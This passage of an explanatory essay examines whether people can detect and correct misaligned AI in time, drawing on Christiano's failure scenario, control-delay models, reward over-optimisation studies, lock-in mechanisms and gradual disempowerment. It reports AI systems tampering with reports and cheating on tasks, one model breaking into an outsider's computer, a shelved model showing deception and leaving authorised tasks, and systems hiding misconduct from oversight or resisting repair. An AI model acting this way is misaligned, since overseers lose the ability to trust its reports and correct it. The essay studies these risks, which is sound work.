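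Physical results are harder to fake than reports, because a false maintenance report doesn't make a broken pump deliver water. But for most of Christiano's story, the systems don't need to fake physical results, because the factories make good products. Working pumps show that the maintenance system can maintain pumps, but they reveal little about what else it is building or could do later. A war between automated armies would be a much harsher physical test, but none takes place in the story.

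Doing the task well may also be the easiest way to look good. Suppose honest work scores 90, undiscovered tampering scores 100, and discovered tampering scores minus 1,000. Tampering then has the higher expected score only if the chance of discovery is below about 0.9%. Developers can make tampering less attractive by raising the penalty or inspecting more often.

This protection weakens when the task is impossible. If honest work scores zero, tampering has a higher expected score whenever the chance of discovery is below about 9%. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened after a task became impossible. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a configuration error kept the task running. The model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into an outsider's computer.

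Developers can give a model impossible tasks and reward it only for admitting failure. Anthropic builds such tasks, but it left early versions out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because its staff found the model more usable without them, and its alignment tests at the time showed only a small difference. It now considers the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of alignment tasks scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

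However, a larger penalty has no effect if a system can prevent it from being imposed. At the end of Christiano's story, the chance of discovery is close to zero, so the size of the penalty no longer matters.

### How likely Christiano thinks this is

Christiano's 2021 story differs from his main forecast. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put each of these at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations. Multiplying those figures would not give the story's probability, because harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely. He expected people in reality to have more time to solve these problems and to make much more progress.

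He was also sceptical that society would be this competent and unified. In one family of scenarios he thought likely, AI systems commit fraud everywhere, everyone can see it, and the mechanisms for correcting them break down. Reality feedback would reveal the fraud in these scenarios, but people would fail to act on it.

For the 2022 argument, he gave a "wild" guess of 40% that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods, meaning it would seriously reduce the usefulness of AI, which is far short of people losing control. He thought there was a good chance things would work out, but also a real chance that people would mishandle even an easy version of the problem. He expected that competent researchers could probably find out by experiment whether a model refrains from all tampering or only avoids the tampering its evaluators would catch.

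Redwood Research's essay gives about a 70% chance that the overselling and cheating it describes will be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks about as hard to check as its author's. Gray Swan's lowest rates are encouraging, though they come from different tasks. But the essay says similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree about whether the work is good. A falling count of known cheating would be least informative on those tasks.

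## Will correction arrive before the divergence is too large to repair?

Whether people correct a divergence before it becomes too large to repair depends on how fast it grows and how long they take to find and correct it.

Three simple models with invented numbers illustrate how growth and delay interact. They are not forecasts. In all three, an uncorrected divergence grows by a constant percentage each month, so it doubles at regular intervals. This assumption favours the proponents, since a divergence that stays the same size may never reach the threshold.

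### A gap that doubles

Suppose people notice a divergence when it reaches 5% and can no longer repair the damage once it reaches 40%. They have three doublings in which to act, from 5% to 10%, then 20%, then 40%.

If they need 24 months to trace and correct the fault, they succeed when the gap doubles every 12 months, because it will have reached 20% by then. If the gap doubles every six months, it passes 40% after 18 months and the correction comes too late. The cutoff is a doubling time of eight months.

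Earlier detection helps less than a faster response. If people notice the gap at 2.5% instead of 5%, they have one more doubling in which to respond, and can cope with a gap that doubles slightly less often than every six months. If they instead halve their response time to 12 months, they can cope with a gap that doubles slightly less often than every four months.

This model assumes that people know the recovery threshold, but in practice they would probably have to guess it. If the true threshold is 20%, even the slower-growing gap reaches it just as they finish their 24 months of work.

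### Larger gaps are easier to find

Sceptics can object that a real gap becomes more likely to be exposed as it grows and hurts more people, rather than staying invisible up to 5% and then becoming obvious. A second model includes this effect.

If the divergence *x* (0.1 for a 10% gap) grows at rate *g*, it increases by *gx* d*t* in a short time d*t*. If the chance of exposure is proportional to the divergence, it is *cx* d*t* over the same time, where *c* is high if faults are easy to detect and low if the system hides them well.

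Dividing the chance of exposure by the growth gives *c*/*g*, because the *x* cancels out. Each extra point of divergence therefore carries the same risk of exposure, whether the gap is at 2% or 30%. The chance that the gap grows by *y* without exposure is then exp(−*cy*/*g*), so the median growth before exposure is (*g*/*c*) ln 2, or about 0.69*g*/*c*.

The median growth before exposure doubles if the gap grows twice as fast or if concealment halves *c*, and quadruples if both happen. The table assumes that the gap starts at 1% and that *c* is 0.5 per month, so a 10% gap has about a 5% chance of exposure each month.

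| Gap doubles every | Median size at exposure | Median time to exposure | Chance of passing 40% before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9% | 38 months | 3% |
| 6 months | 17% | 25 months | 18% |
| 3 months | 33% | 15 months | 43% |

People find the fastest-growing gap soonest, but by then it is almost four times as large as the slowest-growing one. A regulator who recorded only how long each fault had lasted would miss this difference in size and might think that oversight was improving.

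People also need time to correct a gap after it is exposed. If they take another 12 months, the 9% gap doubles to 18%, which they can still repair, but the 17% gap doubles twice to 68%, which is too large to repair.

The result depends on how the chance of exposure rises with the size of the gap. If it rises with the *square* of the gap, perhaps because victims start to find each other, doubling the growth rate increases the typical size at exposure by only about 40%, which would help the sceptics. Proponents can reply that *c* may fall as the system learns which evidence people look for. In Christiano's 2021 story, *c* falls almost to zero, so even a large gap is unlikely to be exposed.

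### Correcting with old information

Oversight is often continuous: regulators tighten or relax rules, and developers retrain their systems. But they respond to reports about how things stood some time ago, like a driver who steers by a video picture that is five seconds old. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and processes steady, describes this with the equation

d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *T*)

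Here the error *x* grows at rate *a*, and people correct it with strength *k*, based on how large it was a time *T* ago. Without the delay, any *k* larger than *a* would make the error shrink.

*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) uses this equation to show how a delay can make an otherwise effective correction fail. For a correction of strength *k*, the error dies away only if the delay *T* is less than arccos(*a*/*k*)/√(*k*² − *a*²). This limit approaches 1/*a* when *k* is barely larger than *a* and falls towards zero as *k* increases, so no correction works if the delay is 1/*a* or longer. The doubling time is 0.69/*a*, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

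When people respond to an error after a long delay, a weak correction can't keep up with the error and a strong one overshoots. They keep correcting after the error is gone, which creates an error in the opposite direction, and they respond to that one too late as well. For example, an AI regulator might restrict systems because of faults that developers have already fixed, then relax the rules just as new faults appear.

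Stronger corrections therefore need more recent information. If the error doubles every 12 months, no correction works with a delay of 17.3 months or more. A correction twice as strong as the growth rate works only if the delay is below 10.5 months, and one five times as strong as the growth rate works only if the delay is below 4.8 months.

Kunisch and Rodrigues also propose a remedy, which is to base the correction on the error predicted for the time it takes effect. This requires a known delay, a good model of how the error grows, and sensors that measure the current error. An engineer controlling a furnace's temperature may have all three, but people overseeing an AI would have to estimate the current divergence from sensors that the AI might have corrupted.

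Real delays also vary, which helps the sceptics' case. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that if a correction works with one fixed delay, it also works when the delays are spread around the same average. Some mixtures of delays work even when the average delay exceeds the limit of 1.44 doubling times. For example, if nine-tenths of the correction is immediate, the error dies away however late the rest arrives, as long as the total strength of correction is more than 1.25 times the growth rate. A few fast and reliable channels can therefore make up for slow ones, provided they respond to the same divergence.

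### Does divergence keep growing?

Growing divergence is an unexplained assumption in the models. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a mathematical reason for it. The paper describes the world as a list of attributes that people care about, such as health, safety and free time. People tell an AI to maximise an indicator that covers only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the AI can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

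Under their first theorem, if the AI's search settles anywhere, every attribute missing from the indicator ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the AI can take resources from it and use them to raise the indicator. The AI doesn't have to deceive anyone or want to cause harm for this to happen.

A further theorem gives two conditions under which people's well-being ends up below any given level. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

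Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The site's total value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The indicator covers only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a total of 16, and none can go below zero. As the AI moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with all four attributes at 5. If the AI continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the total falls to about 14.1, below where it started. The indicator, which counts only revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 2 to 10 and then to 14.1. It rises with the total at first, so the designers have reason to trust it just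 before it becomes misleading.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the theorem explains less than it seems to. He gives an example with two features, happiness and beauty, and an AI that maximises only happiness. If both features start at 3, the AI ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. But if both start at 2, the same final state is a slight improvement on the original total of 4. The loss is limited because beauty can't fall below zero. According to the theorem, people would suffer great harm if the features' minimum values were low enough, but those minimums might not be that low.

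Neth also objects that the theorem's conditions exclude every measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, even though the same problem can arise with such measures. He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which requires that something the indicator omits is above its minimum today, and that any possible world in which it fell to that minimum would be worse than the present one. If this condition holds, maximising the indicator eventually makes people worse off than if they had done nothing. The condition seems reasonable for many public goals. For example, few people would accept a rise in school test scores, however large, if it reduced children's health to the lowest possible level.

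Neither argument gives a rate of growth. Neth points out that the results concern the long run, and that estimating speed would require further assumptions about how the AI searches. The theorem therefore supports the claim that divergence tends to grow under a fixed indicator, but not that it doubles every year or month. If the attributes missing from the indicator have minimum values, the divergence also stops growing once they reach those minimums.

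Some gaps do double steadily. If a Ponzi scheme credits its customers with 12% a year and earns nothing, their invented profits double about every six years. An AI that designs its successors might similarly pass on a flaw and a reason to enlarge it. Other gaps stay roughly constant. Epic's sepsis model was less accurate than the company had reported, but nothing in the Michigan study suggests that the gap was doubling.

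### Changing the indicator in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how people could avoid the bad outcome. In this version of their model, people look at the world at regular intervals and can change the indicator or switch the AI off. Each time, they choose an indicator covering the attributes that matter most at the margin. That indicator is a good guide close to the present state of the world, but may become a bad one further away.

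The method guarantees improvement if the AI cannot leave the area where the indicator is reliable before people next intervene. If the indicator stays reliable for ten units of change and the AI makes one unit a month, people must review the indicator at least every ten months, or every two months if the AI makes five units a month. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the AI must not change the world too quickly relative to people's reaction time. Under their theorem, a fixed indicator can lead to disaster, but people who revise it quickly enough can keep benefiting from the AI.

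The guarantee also requires that the AI not waste resources, for example by destroying a forest to gain one extra dollar. Without that assumption, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the AI off immediately. The AI must also let people change the indicator.

Neth doubts that people could choose the right indicator each time, because they would need to know how much every attribute matters. If they could measure all that, they would hardly need a simplified indicator. He suggests that they instead use the best indicator available, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving. But the harm may arrive late, and people may not be able to tell whether the AI caused it.

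### Over-optimised reward models

Developers can observe this rise and fall in language models. When they train a model on people's judgements, they often use a reward model, a second AI that learns to predict how people would rate an answer. The reward model is an indicator, and the model being trained can learn to score well on it without giving better answers.

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in an experiment that Neth cites. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate its ratings. Then they optimised a language model to score well on the smaller models. As they optimised further, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the scores from the smaller models kept rising.

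When the researchers generated many answers and picked the one with the best reward-model score, the gold score followed the curve *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* are constants. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the loss in gold score.

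Later experiments tested remedies. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023) used several reward models and scored an answer cautiously when the models disagreed. This almost eliminated the decline when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of many answers. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that using several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the models sometimes make the same mistakes. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues (2024) proposed stopping training before the true reward can start to fall, which gives up some possible improvement.

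These results are good evidence that too much optimisation can turn a useful indicator into a harmful one, and that developers can delay or prevent this. They are much weaker evidence about timing, because the experiments measure divergence against the amount of optimisation rather than against time. The researchers could also see the turning point only because they had the gold score, and a developer whose product serves millions of people has no such score for how it affects their lives.

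### The pace of AI progress

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50% horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The tasks are mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems with clear criteria for success.

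In March 2025, METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) estimated the horizon of the leading models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The horizon grows a little over threefold in a year at the older pace and about tenfold at the newer one.

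The trend in METR’s time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

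Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

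None of these figures measures how fast divergence grows. An AI that can do longer jobs might report on them more honestly or less honestly, and AISI's tests found no consistent link between capability and cheating. So it would be a mistake to put 3.6 months into the threshold model and conclude that people have less than 11 months to act.

Capability also affects, less directly, whether correction arrives in time. A more capable AI can change more between reviews and do more work that people don't know how to check. METR reports that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. The automatic score is therefore partly an example of the divergence, because it makes the work look more useful than it is.

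AI is also improving faster at some kinds of work than at others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress clearly accelerated around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that the acceleration may be weaker where correct answers are harder to verify. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

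To replace a failing indicator in time, people need new evaluations, among other things. If AI speeds up the work that indicators measure but not the design of better indicators, people will fall behind. The evidence for such a gap comes from a small number of tasks, though, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on work that is hard to score.

### Christiano on accelerating change

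About two years after *What failure looks like*, a reader asked Christiano why people in that scenario couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the faulty systems with better ones. He answered that they might keep trying and failing, because the problem could be very hard or the effort badly directed. But he said the most important reason the scenario is possible is that change is "accelerating radically". He thought it quite plausible that massive investment in the problem would begin only five to ten years before a singularity, a period of extremely rapid technological change.

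In the threshold model, acceleration leaves people less time to respond. If every doubling takes 12 months, the gap reaches the 40% threshold after 36 months, so a 24-month response is fast enough. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next six and the last three, the gap reaches 40% after 21 months, and the same response comes too late. During the first year, people would see the same growth in both cases.

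Christiano's reason depends on his forecast of massive acceleration. He said a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

The evidence for acceleration has strengthened since he wrote. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck had appeared that would stop a further speed-up. The researcher Tom Davidson (2026) is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report*, he separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating.

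For runaway acceleration to happen, better AI must do more research, the extra research must lead to discoveries, and those discoveries must produce still better AI. Davidson thinks AI has already added much more research labour than he expected. But experiments also need computing power, and a shortage could slow discovery even if AI supplies unlimited labour. He expects full automation sooner than he used to, but thinks runaway acceleration is far from inevitable.

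Faster AI could also speed up correction, as it did in Anthropic's search for past misconduct. But suppose a response takes 12 months of investigation, followed by 12 months of hearings, votes and repairs. If AI cuts the investigation to one month, the response still takes 13 months. If the gap doubles every three months, people would have only nine months before it became too large to repair.

### How much slow adoption helps

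Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI over decades, whatever happens to its capabilities. If they are right, slow adoption limits how large the gap can become, since an AI that maintains a tenth of a city's pumps can't give false reports about 40% of the city's pumps. It also limits how fast the gap grows. If an AI's share of the work doubles every two years and the proportion of its reports that are false stays the same, the number of false reports also doubles every two years. A 5% gap would then grow to 10% during a 24-month response, still far below the threshold.

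In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures on the tasks AI completes for their own staff. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The length of tasks that AI completed at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam discusses several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible.

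Slow performance gains on real work would give people more time to make corrections, but a system that is adopted slowly can still change quickly afterwards. A hospital may take years to buy an AI system, and the supplier may then be able to replace the underlying model overnight. The divergence can then grow faster than the hospital can investigate it.

The response times in earlier cases differ just as widely. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in five days, which by the rule of 1.44 doubling times was fast enough for an error that doubled every four days. The 46 months that passed before Epic's reported overhaul would be too long for an error that doubled faster than about every 32 months. OpenAI was quick partly because it could restore the old model through the same connection that had delivered the faulty one to hundreds of millions of people.

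## What prevents correction after the problem is known?

Feedback from reality can show people that something is wrong, but it can't make them willing or able to fix it. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update because it had a stored copy of the old model, its managers wanted that model back, and the company could manage without the new one. The Post Office, by contrast, heard complaints about Horizon for about two decades and kept defending it.

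Christiano's slow catastrophe depends on this difference. In the slow scenario of *What failure looks like*, AI systems don't directly kill everyone, so the disaster is permanent only if people can't correct it later. Readers wondered why they couldn't, and in 2020 Clarke described five mechanisms of lock-in in response. Short-term incentives, regulatory capture and genuine ambiguity could delay a correction. Dependency on AI and opposition from the AI systems could then make the problem permanent.

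### Clarke's five mechanisms

Short-term incentives can keep a bad system in use even when its users know it is bad. Clarke gives the example of American police departments that use algorithms to predict crime. The algorithms are biased against people of colour, and nobody knows how to design them to achieve something as hard to measure as fairness. But a police chief with a small budget and a target for reported crime does better with a cheap algorithm than with extra staff to think about bias. A chief who gives up the algorithm may see reported crime rise and lose a promotion. Companies and governments face the same pressure if rivals who keep using AI would overtake them. Economists call this a collective action problem because anyone who holds back alone loses, even though everyone might gain if they all held back.

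Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the police example. He argued that someone who took the long view might still prefer a biased algorithm to biased officers if it led to lower crime and lower costs. Clarke accepted the point but said a tolerable algorithm could become entrenched or set a precedent for more powerful ones that do more harm.

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the officials meant to restrain it. According to Clarke, Facebook knew that poor protection of users' data and the spread of misinformation had caused problems in the 2016 presidential election. It still spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules. The spending shows that Facebook tried to influence the rules, but not that it succeeded.

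When a situation is genuinely ambiguous, reasonable people disagree about whether anything is wrong. People have long argued, for example, about whether capitalism's side effects will become catastrophic before growth pays for the technology to deal with them. In Christiano's scenario, people are better off than today for a while, and optimists can point to all the figures that AI systems are improving. Pessimists may have only a vague sense that life is not as good as it could be. Clarke adds that AI-generated misinformation could make agreement harder even if nobody believes it, by distracting the people trying to understand the problem.

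To explain dependency, Clarke imagines researchers discovering that using electricity will eventually make the future worse. People would look for ways to modify the network, and some would try to refute the research, but they would be unlikely to give up electricity. Trying to give it up would destabilise society and might start wars. With AI, people could also lose the skills they would need to take the work back. If AI did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, countries would probably save money by closing medical and law schools. If doctors' careers last 40 years and a country stops training new ones, half of its doctors will have retired after 20 years, including many who could have taught their replacements.

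Even without rebelling, AI systems might also oppose a repair because it would worsen the numbers they pursue. Clarke describes an AI police service whose only goal is to receive as few complaints as possible by the end of the day. With that deadline, it has no reason to run a long advertising campaign telling people that complaining is useless, but it might give better protection to people who don't complain. A system with broader abilities could distract its opponents with other issues, cut funding for research on alternatives or damage the reputations of leading campaigners. It could also change what people want. Stuart Russell argues that the algorithms that choose social media posts push users towards extreme views because extreme users click more predictably, though researchers still dispute how much harm these algorithms do.

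Shah thinks dependency and opposition are the main reasons to expect lock-in, and that the other mechanisms matter less. The history of leaded petrol supports this view. Industry money and scientific doubt delayed a ban for decades, but every country eventually stopped selling it for cars. Drivers could switch to unleaded petrol, and lead couldn't act to prevent its own removal, as an AI system might.

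### Historical precedents

Clarke looked for the five mechanisms in three historical cases, the first of which is climate change. An electricity company that stopped burning fossil fuels on its own would have lost business to companies that continued. BP, Shell, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Total spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union between 2010 and the time of Clarke's essay. Scientists only reached a consensus in the 1990s that people were contributing to climate change. Incentives, lobbying and ambiguity delayed action, but the physics of the climate makes part of the damage permanent.

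Farming may have made the average person's life worse for thousands of years by bringing epidemics, harder labour and a poorer diet, although scholars disagree. Farming communities grew larger than hunter-gatherer communities and displaced them. After some generations, farmers would have found it hard to go back because there were too many of them to live by hunting and gathering, and they had probably lost some of the necessary skills.

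The British colonisation of New Zealand is the closest of the three to Christiano's scenario, and Shah found the comparison surprisingly good. In 1769 the Māori were the only people in New Zealand. The British offered guns and metal tools in exchange for land, and each tribe had a strong reason to accept, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. The trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once well established, they broke agreements about land use, confiscated more land and went to war.

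An honest account of each sale would not have saved the Māori. The guns and the gains from trade were real, but the danger came from the total amount of land sold and from what the British would do once they were strong enough. The comparison with AI works only if AI systems have aims that conflict with people's, as the settlers' aims conflicted with those of the Māori.

These cases show that the mechanisms can work, but not how often they do. Clarke, who chose cases in which people failed to correct a problem, calls them far from decisive and suggests that others look for cases in which the mechanisms failed. None of the three involves both dependency and an opponent. The farmers depended on their crops but faced no opponent, while the Māori faced an opponent but had not handed over the running of their whole society before the conflict began.

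### Removing symptoms

The sceptics' argument that misaligned AI is more like a dishonest employee than like carbon emissions comes from Ben Edelman, who had written a sceptical essay about AI risk with the computer scientist Boaz Barak. In a 2022 discussion with Christiano and others, he said he expected politicians and managers to act once AI failures hurt people or reduced profits.

Another researcher in the discussion agreed that people would act, but predicted that they would fix the wrong thing. In this researcher's story, AI systems start committing something like accounting fraud, and everyone agrees that safety is very important. Someone finds that penalising the fraud in training makes it disappear. Governments require every developer to use this method, and incidents fall. A few critics warn that the systems have only learned to hide their misconduct, but hardly anyone listens.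 When another fraud comes to light, people conclude that the method still needs work. They don't suspect every other system, just as one human fraudster doesn't make them distrust everyone they know. Meanwhile, AI systems take over more of the economy, until they control enough to do catastrophic damage.

Even a careful company could behave this way. Suppose an AI system's misconduct costs its owner $20 million a year. A quick patch costs $1 million and prevents 95% of the losses, while a real repair costs $50 million and prevents all of them. After the patch, the real repair would save the company only another $1 million a year, so it would take 50 years to pay for itself. This calculation leaves out what the remaining fault might cost other people, even if that could one day reach billions. Edelman is right that the company suffers from the fault, but the company has a reason to pay only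 for the part of the repair that reduces its own losses.

The researcher compared this with climate policy, in which governments and large polluters have moved slowly and adopted many measures mainly for show, even though climate change already affects millions of people. The researcher expected the response to AI to be worse for three reasons. Overwhelming evidence might arrive only a few years before AI became too powerful to control, or even afterward. About 80% of the technology needed to deal with climate change already existed or was within reach, but nobody knew what a solution to alignment would look like, so it would be harder to tell a real solution from a useless one. AI was also worth far more than fossil fuels, so companies had more reason to resist limits.

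Another difference supports the researcher's argument. A false repair in AI lowers the incident count, which people would use to judge the repair, whereas a government that only pretends to cut emissions can't stop independent scientists from measuring the carbon dioxide in the air. If every developer uses the same training method, they may also all miss the same kinds of misconduct.

The researcher even thought that if an AI system tried to seize power, failed and killed people in the process, the only results might be a few days of headlines, some political squabbling and a patch for the specific fault. That is a guess about how people would behave, and governments have sometimes responded more seriously to far smaller disasters. Christiano was less pessimistic and thought developers would probably adopt a solution if it was relatively easy. If it was difficult, he expected strong pressure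 to use the quick fix, and teams would tell themselves that someone else would do it if they didn't.

### Why markets and states respond to people

In all these arguments, companies and governments still have some reason to care when people suffer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken that reason even if no AI system plots against anyone.

They distinguish two ways people keep large institutions serving human interests. The first is explicit control, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions depend on people's work, so they have to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because every modern society has had it.

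People in a rich country can easily buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the buyers have money from their own work. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies produce.

States need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators have had to keep enough people working and obeying. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated police would depend on its citizens much less.

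Suppose a government collects 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 20% from taxes on AI profits. A strike that halves wages for a year costs it 40% of its revenue. If the shares are reversed, the same strike costs it only 10%. The strikers are just as angry and the government still knows what they want, but it has much less reason to give way.

Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a belief could thrive even if it was disastrous for every human who accepted it.

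Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers. Any company that refused to let AI make decisions would risk losing to competitors that allowed it. Once people expected AI to take over a profession, they would have less reason to train for it, so the profession would shrink sooner.

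People might remain rich for much of this process, living on investments or government payments while GDP grew rapidly and a rising share of production served AI systems. The GDP figure could then be accurate but no longer a good measure of whether the economy serves people, which is what they use it to judge. In the worse version of this scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to buy food in an economy that looks wealthy.

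### Davidson's objections and Kulveit's reply

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that this process would take power away from everyone. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems did earn wages, they would compete with cheap copies of themselves, so they would probably earn little more than the cost of their computing power. If they earned more, governments could tax their wages at over 50% and give the revenue to people. Davidson therefore expects a few people to become extremely powerful, which he considers a serious but different danger.

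He also finds it hard to imagine how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were honest and did what they wanted. The systems would warn them, and there are only a few dozen of them, so they should be able to reach an agreement. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

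Kulveit replied that ownership and taxes both depend on the state, so people who lived on them would need the state's continued protection. Davidson objected that property already depends on the state. But a worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living. In an economy without wages, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may have nothing after losing a pension.

Kulveit also argued that formal power can become empty. Britain collects taxes in the king's name through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. Similarly, a government's AI systems might serve the government as an institution while ministers approve whatever the systems propose. A reader pointed out that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and his son James II later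 lost the throne. That makes the history look more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, but it also shows that knowledge was not enough, because Charles I knew Parliament was taking his power and could not stop it.

Leaders might also choose to ignore honest advice. One supporter of Kulveit's argument suggested that a leader might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power followed by an AI takeover. Each leader who did so would put pressure on the others to do the same. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no obviously fair way to do that.

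Davidson's most important objection about correction is that a gradual problem gives people time to study it as it develops, and powerful AI could help them respond. If everyone were losing power, they would all have an enormous incentive to stop it. He therefore thinks most work on this danger can wait, whereas people must prepare for a sudden AI takeover in advance.

Time helps people notice and understand a problem, but in this scenario they lose bargaining power as they wait. At the start, when the evidence of harm is weakest, the strikers in the example above have four times as much influence over the government as they do later. Slow change can also fail to alarm anyone. Clarke thinks people might have acted together sooner if climate change had done its damage faster, but is unsure how this applies to AI, because very fast change might leave no time to respond to the first warning.

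After criticizing the scenario, Davidson tried to build the best case for it and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, many of whom prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Careful studies show that these systems give worse information about the future, but their users dismiss the studies, partly because the systems are excellent at questions whose answers people can check. A shrinking minority of sensible people keep some control for now by investing in the stock market, but they have to use misaligned AI to hold on to it. In this scenario the problem is publicly known, but people avoid correcting it because they like the product and the advantages it brings them.

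*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticised *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress would continue without interruption while people lost their influence. The criticism is fair, because building AI takes land, electricity, investment and political permission, and people who are losing their jobs may withhold some of these while they still can. Defenders of these scenarios have to explain why that resistance would fail or come too late.

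### Three decisions in 2026

Events in autumn 2026 give some idea of how much institutions can still do. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

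This decision did catch a hidden fault. Customers had not yet used the model, so they could not have complained about it or lost money because of it. OpenAI also gave up a release while competing closely with Anthropic and Google, a sacrifice that short-term incentives are supposed to prevent. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

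But OpenAI found the fault with its own tests, and managers believed the bad result. The case therefore doesn't show that feedback from reality would expose an oversight indicator that a model had corrupted. Shelving a model also doesn't repair the cause. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, which is the model that cheated in only 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs. That result is some evidence of a real improvement, because Gray Swan is an outside company with private test questions. It isn't proof, since Gray Swan measured cheating on ordinary tasks and may not have tested the behaviour that made OpenAI shelve the earlier model.

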